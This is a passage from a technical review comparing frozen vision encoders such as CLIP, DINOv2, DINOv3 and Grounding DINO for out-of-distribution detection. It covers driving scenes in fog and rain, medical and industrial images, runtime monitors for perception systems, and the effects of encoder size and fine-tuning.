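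The ranking changed when the ID training images and the test images had different styles. In one test, the training images covered five of DomainNet's styles and the test images came from the sixth. The detector had to accept known classes in the new style and flag new classes. CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.817 with MCM, while DINOv2 reached 0.722 with class means. Cappio Borlino and colleagues explain that a class name isn't tied to any visual style, whereas features from training images are. CLIP's advantage came from the text, since its image features alone did worse than DINOv2's.

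### Newer encoders

None of the comparisons above includes DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests frozen features from DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) uses DINOv3 to detect new classes with CIFAR as the ID set, but its detection experiment compares classifiers trained on the same features, so it can't show whether DINOv3 is better than another encoder.

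*Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) reports that DINOv3 beat DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP at detecting industrial defects from a single example image. A defect is usually a small change to a familiar object, so the best encoder for finding defects may not be the best for recognising new kinds of object.

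## Which encoder notices changes in weather, light and image quality?

On street scenes, Grounding DINO and CLIP detect changes in weather and light much better than DINOv2. However, DINOv2 beats CLIP at detecting new object classes on ImageNet when the detector uses only images. Most of the evidence comes from Keser and colleagues, who compared 19 pretrained encoders as monitors for self-driving cars: eight versions of CLIP, five of DINO, four of DINOv2 and two of Grounding DINO. The monitor gives each camera image a single score and needs no access to the car's perception network, which a supplier may keep secret.

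### The driving tests

In most of the tests, the ID images were German street scenes from Cityscapes. Keser and colleagues fitted the detectors to its training images and used its validation images as the ID test set. To test changed conditions, they used Cityscapes images with computer-generated fog at two densities, raindrops on the lens, or lens flare.

The photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night come from ACDC, a driving dataset in which each picture taken in bad conditions is paired with one of the same place in clear conditions. For these four tests, clear ACDC pictures replace Cityscapes as the in-distribution set, so a detector can't succeed just by telling one dataset from another.

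They tried five detectors with each encoder: average similarity, similarity to the mean, a Gaussian mixture, a normalizing flow and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The SVM maps the features z to a higher-dimensional space, φ(z), and finds a plane that separates most ID images from the origin with as wide a margin as possible. The familiarity score is w·φ(z) − ρ, where w is perpendicular to the plane and ρ determines how far the plane lies from the origin. Images on the far side of the plane from the origin score above zero.

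### Fog, rain, snow and night

The table shows FPR95 with a normalizing flow for one of the two best encoders in each family.

| Condition | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 67% | 52% | 83% | **36%** |
| Dense synthetic fog | 21% | 9% | 54% | **0%** |
| Synthetic lens flare | 47% | 33% | 80% | **5%** |
| Synthetic rain | 4% | **0%** | 35% | **0%** |
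| Real fog | **4%** | 35% | 46% | 8% |
| Real night | 23% | 27% | 31% | **2%** |
| Real rain | **22%** | 58% | 58% | 35% |
| Real snow | **3%** | 34% | 28% | 4% |

Grounding DINO is best or tied for best on all the synthetic tests and at night, while CLIP is best on real fog, rain and snow. The difference on snow is too small to matter, since one percentage point is a few photographs at most.

Synthetic and real rain give very different results because they look different. The synthetic images have drops on the lens, and Grounding DINO's detector flags all of these images. ACDC's rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped, and the same detector misses 35% of them.

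Some of CLIP's results improve with a simpler detector. For the night pictures, average similarity on the features of a smaller CLIP ResNet (RN50x4) has an FPR95 of 7%, compared with 34% for the flow and 43% for the Gaussian mixture. For real rain, the one-class SVM lowers the RN50x64's FPR95 from 22% to 14%. These are the best of 40 combinations of CLIP encoder and detector, chosen by their performance on the test images, so results on new images would probably be somewhat worse.

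Detectors that use DINOv2 features often miss synthetic fog and lens flare. With the two larger versions of DINOv2, they accept 54% to 84% of images with dense fog as in-distribution, depending on the version and on whether the detector is a flow or a Gaussian mixture. With the two smaller versions, they accept 48% to 66%. With all four, they accept at least 72% of images with lens flare. DINOv2 was also the weakest of the three encoders Bhuyan tested on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10C.

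The random changes to images during DINOv2's training can't fully explain this, because DINO's training uses similar changes in colour and blur, yet its ViT-B/8 with a flow accepts only 9% of the images with dense fog. Another possible cause is the training data. According to Keser and colleagues, DINOv2's training images include Cityscapes and ACDC, and an encoder trained on streets in many kinds of weather may learn to produce similar features for a street whatever the weather.

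The choice of detectors may also partly explain the poor result. None of the five is k-NN, which detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images from DINOv2's features far more reliably than a diffusion model did. DINOv2 with k-NN might therefore detect more of the fog.

DINOv2 does detect larger changes. With a flow or a Gaussian mixture, its two larger versions accept at most 1% of the images from the Indian Driving Dataset and from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a set of road scenes with unusual objects. Both datasets change both the content and the conditions. The best CLIP and Grounding DINO models also detect nearly all of these images, so these tests are weak evidence about which encoder is better.

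### One architecture, three kinds of training

The benchmark includes ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet labels, on CLIP's captions and with DINO's self-distillation. The table gives each encoder's AUROC with a Gaussian mixture. Lost and Found shows real obstacles on the road, and a generative model painted the synthetic objects into Cityscapes images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Lost and Found | Synthetic objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
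|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.76 | 0.84 | **0.92** | **0.94** |
| CLIP | **0.90** | **0.89** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DINO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

CLIP's training helps an encoder detect new objects, while training on labels helps it detect fog and rain. Keser and colleagues conclude that ImageNet is enough for learning about environmental changes, but that broader data helps with detecting new objects. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because CLIP's ResNet-50 has a slightly modified architecture as well as different training images.

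CLIP's disadvantage on fog also depends on the detector. With a flow as the detector, the ImageNet-trained encoder has an AUROC of 0.93. For CLIP, the paper gives 0.86 in its main comparison but 0.94 in its detailed results, so it's unclear which encoder detects fog better.

DINO used the same ImageNet images as the label-trained encoder, so its lower scores must come from its training method, self-distillation. But this method seems to suit ViT-B/8 better than ResNet-50, since DINO's ViT-B/8 reaches 0.88 on dense fog with a Gaussian mixture and 0.97 with a flow.

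A second comparison uses the Swin-B architecture with a flow. Replacing ImageNet training with Grounding DINO's lowers FPR95 from 44% to 16% on Lost and Found, from 53% to 2% on synthetic objects and from 35% to 0% on dense fog. Part of this gain may come from the fact that Keser and colleagues joined the outputs of Grounding DINO's last three layers, since earlier layers can keep information about texture and appearance that the last one drops.

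The tests also covered detectors that use the outputs or internal signals of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. This network had a ResNet-50 encoder trained on Cityscapes. One of the detectors, GradNorm, bases its score on the size of the network's gradients. It accepted 6% of the images with dense fog and none with synthetic rain, while CLIP's ResNet-50 with a Gaussian mixture accepted 47% and 43%. But GradNorm also accepted 94% of the images with synthetic objects. Detecting bad weather may therefore not require a separate encoder, but the segmentation network's own signals can miss new objects.

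### Obstacles on the road

The encoders rank differently on road obstacles than on ImageNet, where Zhao and colleagues found DINOv2 far ahead of CLIP-type encoders. The table shows each encoder family's lowest FPR95 across all its versions and the five detectors.

| Encoder family | Lost and Found | Synthetic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | **16%** | **2%** |
| CLIP | 23% | 42% |
| DINOv2 | 30% | 63% |
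| DINO | 45% | 59% |

One likely reason is the size of the objects. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one main object, whereas a box on the road fills only a small part of a street scene. A single feature vector for the whole image may hardly reflect the box. Grounding DINO learned to locate objects within larger scenes, which probably helps. The detectors also differ, since DINOv2's best results on ImageNet came from k-NN.

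Neither obstacle test isolates the obstacle completely. The Lost and Found pictures come from different drives than the Cityscapes pictures, so a detector may partly respond to the street or the recording. Testing it on Lost and Found streets without obstacles would show how large this effect is. The synthetic objects appear in Cityscapes scenes, but the generative model may have left traces that an encoder can detect.

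Grounding DINO is also the slowest of the four families. On full-resolution images, its Swin-B encoder processed 16 frames a second and its smaller Swin-T processed 27, compared with 31 for CLIP's RN50x64 and 64 for CLIP's ResNet-50. Swin-T is nearly as good as Swin-B on most of the weather tests and equally good on Lost and Found, but its FPR95 with synthetic objects is 20%.

### Should changed conditions raise an alarm?

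A monitor built on CLIP could react to a new camera as well as to dense fog, though a driver would probably want a warning only about the fog. Ramos and colleagues hid the central 95% of each photograph, which removed almost all information about its subject, and trained a linear classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the features. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 20% with every CLIP-type encoder and 30% with some of them, while no self-supervised encoder reached 30%.

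Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept images taken under changed conditions as ID, because flagging every change works against machine learning's aim of generalising beyond the training data. In one of their tests, a system learns to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Chest X-rays from other hospitals count as ID, while pictures of hand bones or CT scans count as OOD.

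They propose a score that tries to ignore appearance. It assumes that an image's content s and style n vary independently, so the density of its features z is p(z) = p(s) p(n). The familiarity of the content alone is then

log p(s) = log p(z) − log p(n).

Yang and colleagues estimate p(z) from the network's final features and p(n) from the means and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs, which mainly reflect style. If fog lowers both log-densities by 30, subtracting one from the other cancels the change, and a foggy picture of a known class still looks familiar. A clear-weather photo of a new animal lowers only log p(z), so it looks unfamiliar. The assumption that content and style are independent is doubtful when they go together, as with polar bears and snow.

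Most existing detectors are sensitive to changes in appearance. When *OpenOOD v1.5* counts changed pictures of ImageNet classes as ID, the AUROC of most detectors on near-OOD images falls by more than 10 percentage points. The paper argues against flagging these pictures because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call an oddly lit dog unknown, and because a system that withholds its answer on flagged pictures loses the benefit of a classifier that can handle them.

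*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) provides evidence for the second reason. For each of the seven detectors it examines, a threshold that rejects many images of new classes also rejects many changed images that the classifier labelled correctly.

But classifiers also make more mistakes on changed pictures. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a ResNet-50 classifier correctly labels 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 54.4% when the test includes the changed ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues for detecting covariate shift because classifiers are expected to perform worse under it, for example at night.

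*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) notes that recent studies divide changed images into ID and OOD instead of treating them all alike, but that each study uses its own definition.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue instead that a monitor should reject the images a particular model gets wrong and accept the rest, whatever distribution they come from.

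They illustrate this with a ResNet-34 classifier on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy falls from 93.7% on the original images (brightness factor 1) to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at factors of 2, 3 and 4. If a detector flags every brightened image and no original ones, about 80% of its alarms at a factor of 2 are for images the classifier gets right. At a factor of 4, about 62% are for images it gets wrong. The detector would also miss all the classifier's errors on the original images.

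Under semantic shift, the object is outside the classifier's classes, so the classifier is always wrong and an alarm is always justified. Under covariate shift, such as a known object in fog, the classifier may still be right. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across 54 combinations of network and OOD set and found that results on OOD detection did not show which detector was best at catching errors.

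Keser and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar street scenes lead to more errors. They trained three segmentation networks on Cityscapes and applied them to the Indian Driving Dataset. They then ranked the Indian images by familiarity, using Grounding DINO with a flow fitted to Cityscapes, and measured mean intersection over union (mIoU) on the most familiar ones. For each class, mIoU divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the total area that either covers. It then averages over the classes, with 100 as a perfect score.

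| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | **49.38** | **50.52** | **38.36** |

All three networks did better on the more familiar images, even though the monitor had no information about the networks. This is evidence that distance from the training data can help predict errors. But the improvement is modest. The ResNet-50 network gained 5.8 points after three quarters of the images were removed, and its mean accuracy (the share of correctly labelled pixels, averaged over the classes) rose only from 62.84% to 65.19%.

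The experiment also doesn't show that the monitor would work as an alarm. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of the Cityscapes images, the same detector rejects essentially all the Indian images, including the most familiar quarter, so a car in India would get an almost constant alarm. The monitor improved results only by ranking the images, with a much looser cutoff.

The Indian scenes differ from Cityscapes in both content and conditions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of weather or light. It would also help to compare against the segmentation network's own confidence, which might predict errors better. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that they removed the rejected images, which assumes that both the handover and the backup driver are perfectly reliable.

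### Deciding which conditions to allow

A system's designer can also settle part of the question in advance by specifying the conditions in which the system may operate. For a system that locates the runway in images taken during landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) permits only clear daylight, without fog or rain, and a limited range of aircraft positions and angles.

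They divide the monitoring into three tasks. The first monitor checks whether the conditions are permitted, the second checks whether an image taken in permitted conditions resembles the training data, and the third looks for signs that the runway detector has made an error. Under this scheme, fog justifies an alarm even if the system could still find the runway, because it wasn't designed to land in fog.

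Checking the conditions can be hard in practice. The experiment's images came with the aircraft's position and angles but no weather data, so the first monitor couldn't detect fog. The other two monitors were tested on images with artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness changes. One of these two compares images with the training data using only brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags an image if any of these values is extreme.

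A frozen encoder could take over this comparison. Because it is separate from the runway detector, its alarm would depend on the image and not on how the detector interprets it. The designer could control which changes raise an alarm by choosing the ID images. Dario and colleagues removed the 36% of their training images that fell outside the permitted positions and angles. For a car that has to drive in fog, the designer would instead add images of foggy streets to the ID set, if tests show that the car's perception system can handle them.

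## Do the features work on medical and industrial images?

On medical images, frozen general-purpose features can reveal a change of scanner or patient age, but they often miss differences that matter to a specialist, such as tumour tissue or a new kind of skin lesion. There are three possible explanations, each with its own remedy:

- **Missing training data.** The encoder saw too few similar images to learn the relevant distinctions. An encoder trained on such images should do better.
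- **Wrong spatial scale.** The features describe the whole image, while the relevant difference covers only a small part of it. Features for individual patches should help.
- **Wrong invariances.** The features ignore differences that matter or respond to ones that don't. This calls for different training, or for ID images that include the harmless variation.

### Tumours in tissue images

The clearest evidence that missing training data is a problem comes from PatchCamelyon, a dataset of small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes. Ding and colleagues used patches without tumour as the ID set and patches with tumour as OOD. With the k-NN score, DINO trained on ordinary photographs had an AUROC of 0.608, while UNI, an encoder trained on pathology slides, had 0.884.

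DINO's result is only a little better than chance, although its average AUROC with the same score was 0.873 when ImageNet was the ID set. Both encoders were tested on the same images with the same detector, so the gap of 0.276 must come from the encoders. They differ in training method as well as data, because UNI was trained with DINOv2's method. But on ImageNet, replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised the average AUROC by only 0.058, so the training method probably explains little of the gap.

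UNI's training slides presumably included many tumours, so the result says little about diseases missing from a specialist encoder's own training data.

*StaDis* (2025) also uses a specialist pathology encoder, CONCH, and reports that a new detector improves AUROC by 7.91% at detecting abnormal tissue patches. This figure doesn't measure the benefit of the specialist encoder.

### New devices and new lesions

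General-purpose features do better on some other medical tests. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, used a frozen ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer trained with class labels, on three kinds of image:

- **Cells on microscope slides.** The OOD images came from other imaging devices, or from other cancer types and species.
- **Chest X-rays.** Adults were ID and children were OOD.
- **Skin lesions.** Non-melanocytic lesions were ID. Melanocytic lesions, which develop from pigment-producing cells and include moles and melanomas, were OOD.

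The table gives the AUROC of four detectors. Only the class version of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses unit-length features, needs labels.

| OOD images | k-NN | Class Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, other devices | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.865 | **0.934** |
| Cells, other cancers and species | 0.801 | **0.838** | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| X-rays of children | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.927 | **0.940** |
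| Melanocytic skin lesions | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.509 | **0.592** |

All four detectors handle changes of device and age fairly well, but they are close to chance on skin lesions. So features from a general-purpose encoder can be useful on medical images, though they seem to lack some of the finer distinctions that a specialist would make.

The encoder may not be the only reason for the poor result on skin. The ID training set had just 1,535 images of several kinds of lesion, which gives a detector few examples to learn from. Testing a specialist skin encoder on the same images would show how much the encoder matters, but Di Salvo and colleagues leave specialist encoders to future work.

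They also trained a linear classifier on the frozen features and used its highest softmax probability as the familiarity score. This score's AUROC on cells from other devices was 0.467, slightly worse than chance. The features contain information about the device, since k-NN reaches 0.909, but the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect it.

### Reconstructing images or features

An older approach to medical images is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on normal images only. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* explains that such a network can't faithfully rebuild abnormal regions, so a large reconstruction error suggests an abnormality.

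According to *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images*, pixel-by-pixel errors are often too sensitive to edges and background, and they miss differences in what the image shows.

MaRS, the detector that Di Salvo and colleagues propose, reconstructs frozen features instead. Its autoencoder compresses the 384 features z to 128 numbers and rebuilds them as ẑ. The residual is r = z − ẑ, and the score is

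rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the ID residuals. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residual. The "Autoencoder" column in the table uses the squared length of r, which treats all directions alike.

The Mahalanobis version raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860. This average includes a test on images from unrelated medical applications, which all the detectors in the table detected almost perfectly. The k-NN score averaged 0.838, so reconstructing features can work slightly better than measuring distances between them, but only with a suitable score.

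Di Salvo and colleagues didn't test reconstruction from pixels, so their results don't show whether frozen features make that approach obsolete. They repeated the X-ray and skin tests with larger encoders and with DINOv3. MaRS beat the class version of the Mahalanobis distance in almost all of them, which suggests its advantage doesn't depend on one kind of pretraining.

### Almonds on a sorting machine

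Industrial images can differ just as much from ordinary photographs. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents 3.1 million pictures of small objects in 444 classes, 387 of them foods. A camera in a prototype sorting machine photographed each object in free fall against a blue background.

The dataset has four ID tasks, such as telling apart seven almond-related classes or 12 varieties of wheat. For each task, there are four grades of OOD image:

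- **Near:** other foods from the dataset.
- **Far:** non-food objects, such as glass and stones.
- **Extreme:** photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures.
- **Synthetic:** generated images of 25 types, such as noise and plain colours.

Krumpl and colleagues tested three CLIP-based methods on the almond task. MCM compares an image with the class names, GL-MCM also compares parts of the image with the names, and GalLop learns its text prompts from 16 ID training images. The table gives AUROC for each grade and FPR95 averaged over all four.

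| Method | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.437 | 0.375 | 0.229 | 0.096 | 98.3% |
| GL-MCM | 0.434 | 0.360 | 0.184 | 0.138 | 98.5% |
| GalLop | **0.737** | **0.728** | **0.688** | **0.873** | **86.2%** |

CLIP also recognised the almond classes poorly. Its accuracy was 20.3% with standard prompts and 34.7% after the researchers tuned them, compared with about 14% for guessing. GalLop reached 78.5%, and a ResNet-18 trained on the almond images reached 95.5%.

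Krumpl and colleagues attribute these failures to gaps in the pretraining data. Images like theirs are rare or absent in public web collections, so CLIP never learned to interpret them. They conclude that CLIP and similar models "cannot serve as a universal solution for OOD detection".

The AUROCs suggest a different explanation for part of the failure. CLIP distinguishes almonds from synthetic images, but MCM ranks them the wrong way round. MCM scored the synthetic image as more familiar than the almond in about 90% of pairs, so reversing the score would give an AUROC of about 0.90.

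The class names may be the cause. All seven classes are related to almonds, so a picture of an almond may match every name about equally well. If there were three names and an almond had a similarity of 0.30 to each, its MCM score would be 1/3, the lowest possible. A plain blue image with similarities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 would score 0.36, so it would count as more familiar even though it matches every name less well.

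All three methods rely on CLIP's text encoder, so their results don't show how well CLIP's image features would work alone. A k-NN score on those features would test the claim about coverage more directly.

Another experiment by Krumpl and colleagues suggests that pretraining on ordinary photographs can help with almonds. They trained a small ConvNeXt on the almond classes, once from scratch and once from ImageNet weights. Starting from ImageNet raised the k-NN score's AUROC on near-OOD images from 0.838 to 0.906, and ViM's from 0.622 to 0.932. But GRAM, the best detector for the network trained from scratch, did worse on far-OOD images after pretraining (FPR95 rose from 22.4% to 40.2%). These networks were also not frozen, so the gains might be smaller for frozen features.

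Training on the right images doesn't solve the problem either. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, was the best of 22 detectors on networks trained from scratch. It still accepted 35.7% of near-OOD images on average, and 57.6% of cigarette butts on the almond task. These figures are for a threshold that rejects 5% of good food, which Krumpl and colleagues consider too wasteful for a real sorting machine. At a threshold that rejects only 1%, GRAM accepted 54.6% of near-OOD images.

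### Small defects need patch features

A scratch or a missing pin may cover less than 1% of a picture, so it may barely change the features of the whole image. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* illustrates this by adding artificial defects of increasing size to a photograph. With both SigLIP and DINOv2, larger defects move the features further from those of the original.

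An invented example shows why scoring individual patches helps. Suppose an encoder divides an image into 1,024 patches, and each normal patch has an unfamiliarity score of about 1. A defect raises the scores of ten patches to 9. The average over all patches rises only to 1.08, which may be within the normal variation between good products, but the average of the ten highest scores rises from about 1 to 9.

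Whole-image features can dilute the signal from a small defect, much as averaging patch features would, even when they are not a simple average. They may do the same with obstacles in street scenes.

The detector in this study uses frozen patch features and needs only one defect-free image per category. To train it, the researchers paste artificial defects into these images. A small network, φ, learns to turn the patch features of the altered image back into those of the original. For a new image, each patch with features f gets the score

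‖φ(f) − f‖²,

which is large if φ has to change the features a lot to make them look normal. The image's score is the average of its ten highest patch scores.

The table shows the results on MVTec-AD, which covers defects in ten kinds of object and five textures. Region overlap measures how well the highlighted area matches each defect.

| Encoder | AUROC for whole images | Region overlap |
|---|---|---|
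| DINOv3 | **0.961** | **92.8%** |
| DINOv2 | 0.952 | 92.5% |
| DINO | 0.883 | 87.8% |
| SigLIP | 0.878 | 71.1% |
| CLIP | 0.790 | 70.9% |
| WideResNet | 0.731 | 75.6% |

DINOv3 and DINOv2 locate defects best by a wide margin, and all three DINO encoders do much better than SigLIP and CLIP. This fits how the encoders were trained, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn to predict the content of masked patches, while SigLIP and CLIP learn from captions, which rarely include a defect's location.

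CLIP's result is partly due to image size, though. Its images were 224 pixels wide, which gives 196 patches, while DINOv3 and SigLIP used images 512 pixels wide, which gives 1,024. Ten patches therefore cover about 5% of the image for CLIP but only 1% for DINOv3, so CLIP's score averages in more normal material around a small defect. SigLIP is a fairer comparison because it had as many patches as DINOv3, and it was still 0.083 behind.

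The detector also matters. WinCLIP, which uses CLIP's text encoder along with its image features, had an AUROC of 0.928 in the same one-image test, so CLIP can detect many of these defects with a method designed for it.

DINOv3's patch features worked best when taken from layer 10 of 12, possibly because the last layer keeps less detail about position.

These results support the spatial-scale explanation only indirectly. Comparing patch features with whole-image features from the same encoder would test it more directly. The results also suggest that general-purpose encoders can work on some industrial images. MVTec-AD shows things like bottles, screws and carpets, which are probably much more common in web photographs than almonds falling past a blue light.

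### Responding to the wrong differences

The features can also respond to harmless differences. In MVTec-AD, the detector can miss a screw's defect if the screw lies at a different angle from the one in the training image. AUROC was 0.848 for screws but 1.000 for carpet, leather and tiles, where orientation matters less. With four training images instead of one, the AUROC for screws rose to 0.890, perhaps because the additional images showed more orientations.

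In pathology, harmless differences between images come from the laboratory and the scanner. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found that these differences affected all 20 pathology encoders it tested. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* compared seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. Even the best model lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions, and differences between scanners were a dominant cause.

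Missing training data can't easily explain this, because most of these encoders were trained on tissue images. Both studies tested the encoders' robustness, not OOD detection. But if a scanner changes the features enough to cause classification errors, it could also make a detector flag healthy tissue.

There is less evidence that encoders ignore differences that matter. DINO's training alters colours at random, but this is probably not the main reason for its poor result on PatchCamelyon. Although the changes might make its features less sensitive to the colours of stained tissue, UNI detects tumours much better and was trained with DINOv2's method, which also alters colours. A proper test would be to train the same encoder on the same tissue images with and without the colour changes.

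Unwanted sensitivity to scanners and stains may be easier to fix. In the soft tissue study, adding a few slides stained elsewhere to the classifier's training data recovered much of the lost accuracy. For a detector, the equivalent is adding healthy tissue from several laboratories and scanners to the ID set. This requires no tumour images or changes to the encoder, but a broader ID set could also make some tumours harder to detect.

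## Do larger encoders or fine-tuning improve detection?

Larger versions of DINOv3 detect new object classes much better than the small version, even with frozen weights and no class labels. Some other encoders improve much less with size. Fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on the ID task, can help a detector find new classes that resemble the known ones, but it can also make the features less sensitive to images from entirely different sources.

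### The early case for fine-tuning

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) suggested that fine-tuning is important for near-OOD detection. The researchers took ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 0.955 for a ViT-B/16 and 0.962 for a ResNet-ViT hybrid, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier result. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they sorted the images themselves.

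Some of this success came from the pretraining. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned DINO's ViT-B/16, which was pretrained without labels, and got an AUROC of 0.888. A ViT pretrained with labels reached 0.931, even when they stopped its fine-tuning early to match DINO's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The clearest evidence for fine-tuning itself comes from a test by Fort and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on the ID images plus one labelled image from each OOD class. Its AUROC was 0.887 with the original features and 0.987 with the fine-tuned ones. With 100 images per OOD class, the gap was smaller, at 0.977 and 0.997. The test shows that fine-tuning made the two datasets easier to separate, but not how much it helps an ordinary detector, which usually has no OOD examples to train on.

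A frozen CLIP model came close without any training images. It reached 0.947 when Fort and colleagues gave it the class names of both datasets, but only 0.695 with the CIFAR-100 names alone, so the higher score also depended on advance knowledge of the OOD images.

The success of fine-tuned ViTs may also depend on their training. According to Müller and Hein, the ViTs with the best Mahalanobis results in earlier studies were all base-size models trained with the same carefully tuned mix of data augmentation and regularization.

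### Two detectors for frozen features

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil asked whether newer encoders still need fine-tuning. They kept the encoders frozen and fitted two label-free detectors to the in-distribution features. One detector uses the global Mahalanobis distance.

The other detector, ReSCOPED, examines the density close to an image's features. It uses a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters, which takes two minutes to train on one graphics card. The model learns s(z), the slope of the log-density at z. ReSCOPED then compares the squared slope with the curvature:

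T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), with κ(z) = −Σ ∂s_j/∂z_j.

The curvature κ measures how quickly the slope changes, summed over all features. The squared slope and the curvature have the same average over the ID distribution, so their ratio is a natural measure of whether a point is typical.

For example, a standard Gaussian with 100 features has s(z) = −z and κ(z) = 100, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/100. Nearly all points drawn from it have a length close to 10, which gives a T of about 1. A point of length 20 has a T of 4. The centre has a T of 0, and almost no points lie near it, even though the density is highest there.

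In this example, T is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by 100. A Mahalanobis detector treats the centre as the most familiar point, whereas ReSCOPED fits a smooth density to the T values of the ID training images and flags any value that is rare among them, whether high or low. ReSCOPED can therefore catch an image whose features fall in the empty middle of the ID data. Real features are not Gaussian, so their typical T may differ from 1, but the method only requires T to be consistent across ID images.

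Scoring an image takes one pass through the small diffusion model and one extra derivative, which is less computation than Ding and colleagues' likelihood method requires.

Barkley and colleagues used OOD images to choose one ReSCOPED setting, the fixed noise level at which they compute the slope. They chose it by testing SVHN against CelebA, and both datasets also appear in their main tests. This probably matters little, because detection was about equally good over a broad range of noise levels.

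### Larger versions of DINOv3

The hardest tests use ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as the ID set. The OOD images come from the near-OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3.

| Encoder | Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-S) | Mahalanobis | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.707 |
| Small (ViT-S) | ReSCOPED | 0.617 | 0.612 | 0.614 |
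| Base (ViT-B) | Mahalanobis | 0.795 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Base (ViT-B) | ReSCOPED | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Large (ViT-L) | Mahalanobis | **0.865** | 0.908 | **0.887** |
| Large (ViT-L) | ReSCOPED | 0.855 | **0.910** | 0.882 |

Mahalanobis and ReSCOPED both improve a great deal with larger encoders. The average gap between them shrinks from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.037 with the base one and 0.005 with the large one. Mahalanobis is ahead with the small encoder and ReSCOPED with the base one.

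Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders get better. The two detectors they compared score well below 1, so the gap between them isn't closing just because they have run out of room to improve. They leave open whether other detectors would converge in the same way.

Larger encoders also make new classes easier to detect when CIFAR-10 is the ID set. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the Mahalanobis AUROC rises from 0.864 to 0.923 and then 0.970. On the house numbers in SVHN, it instead falls from 0.997 to 0.990 and then 0.983. The drop is small, but the share of pairs that the detector ranks wrongly grows from 0.3% to 1.7%. Perhaps larger encoders give less weight to the simple visual differences between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, though no experiment in the study tests this.

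On the task that Fort and colleagues used, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3 reached 0.943 without labels, close to the 0.955 of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16. A good result on this task therefore no longer requires fine-tuning. But fine-tuning might still improve DINOv3, because the comparison is between a newer, larger frozen encoder and an older fine-tuned one.

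A newer encoder isn't always better. With the Mahalanobis distance and CIFAR-10 as ID, base-size DINOv3 does better than DINOv2 of the same size on house numbers (0.990 against 0.829) but worse on CIFAR-100's new classes (0.923 against 0.952). With ReSCOPED, DINOv3 does better on both datasets.

### Does size help other encoders?

Three sizes of one encoder family can't establish a general rule. Even if size had no effect, three different scores would rise with size one time in six. All four series of results in the table rise, but they come from the same three encoders and the same ID images, so they aren't independent.

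The study covers 59 combinations of encoder and task, but DINOv3 is the only image encoder it tests in more than one size. The only other size comparison uses three sizes of the language model Qwen3 on text. Both detectors worked best with the largest Qwen3, which suggests that the effect isn't unique to DINOv3.

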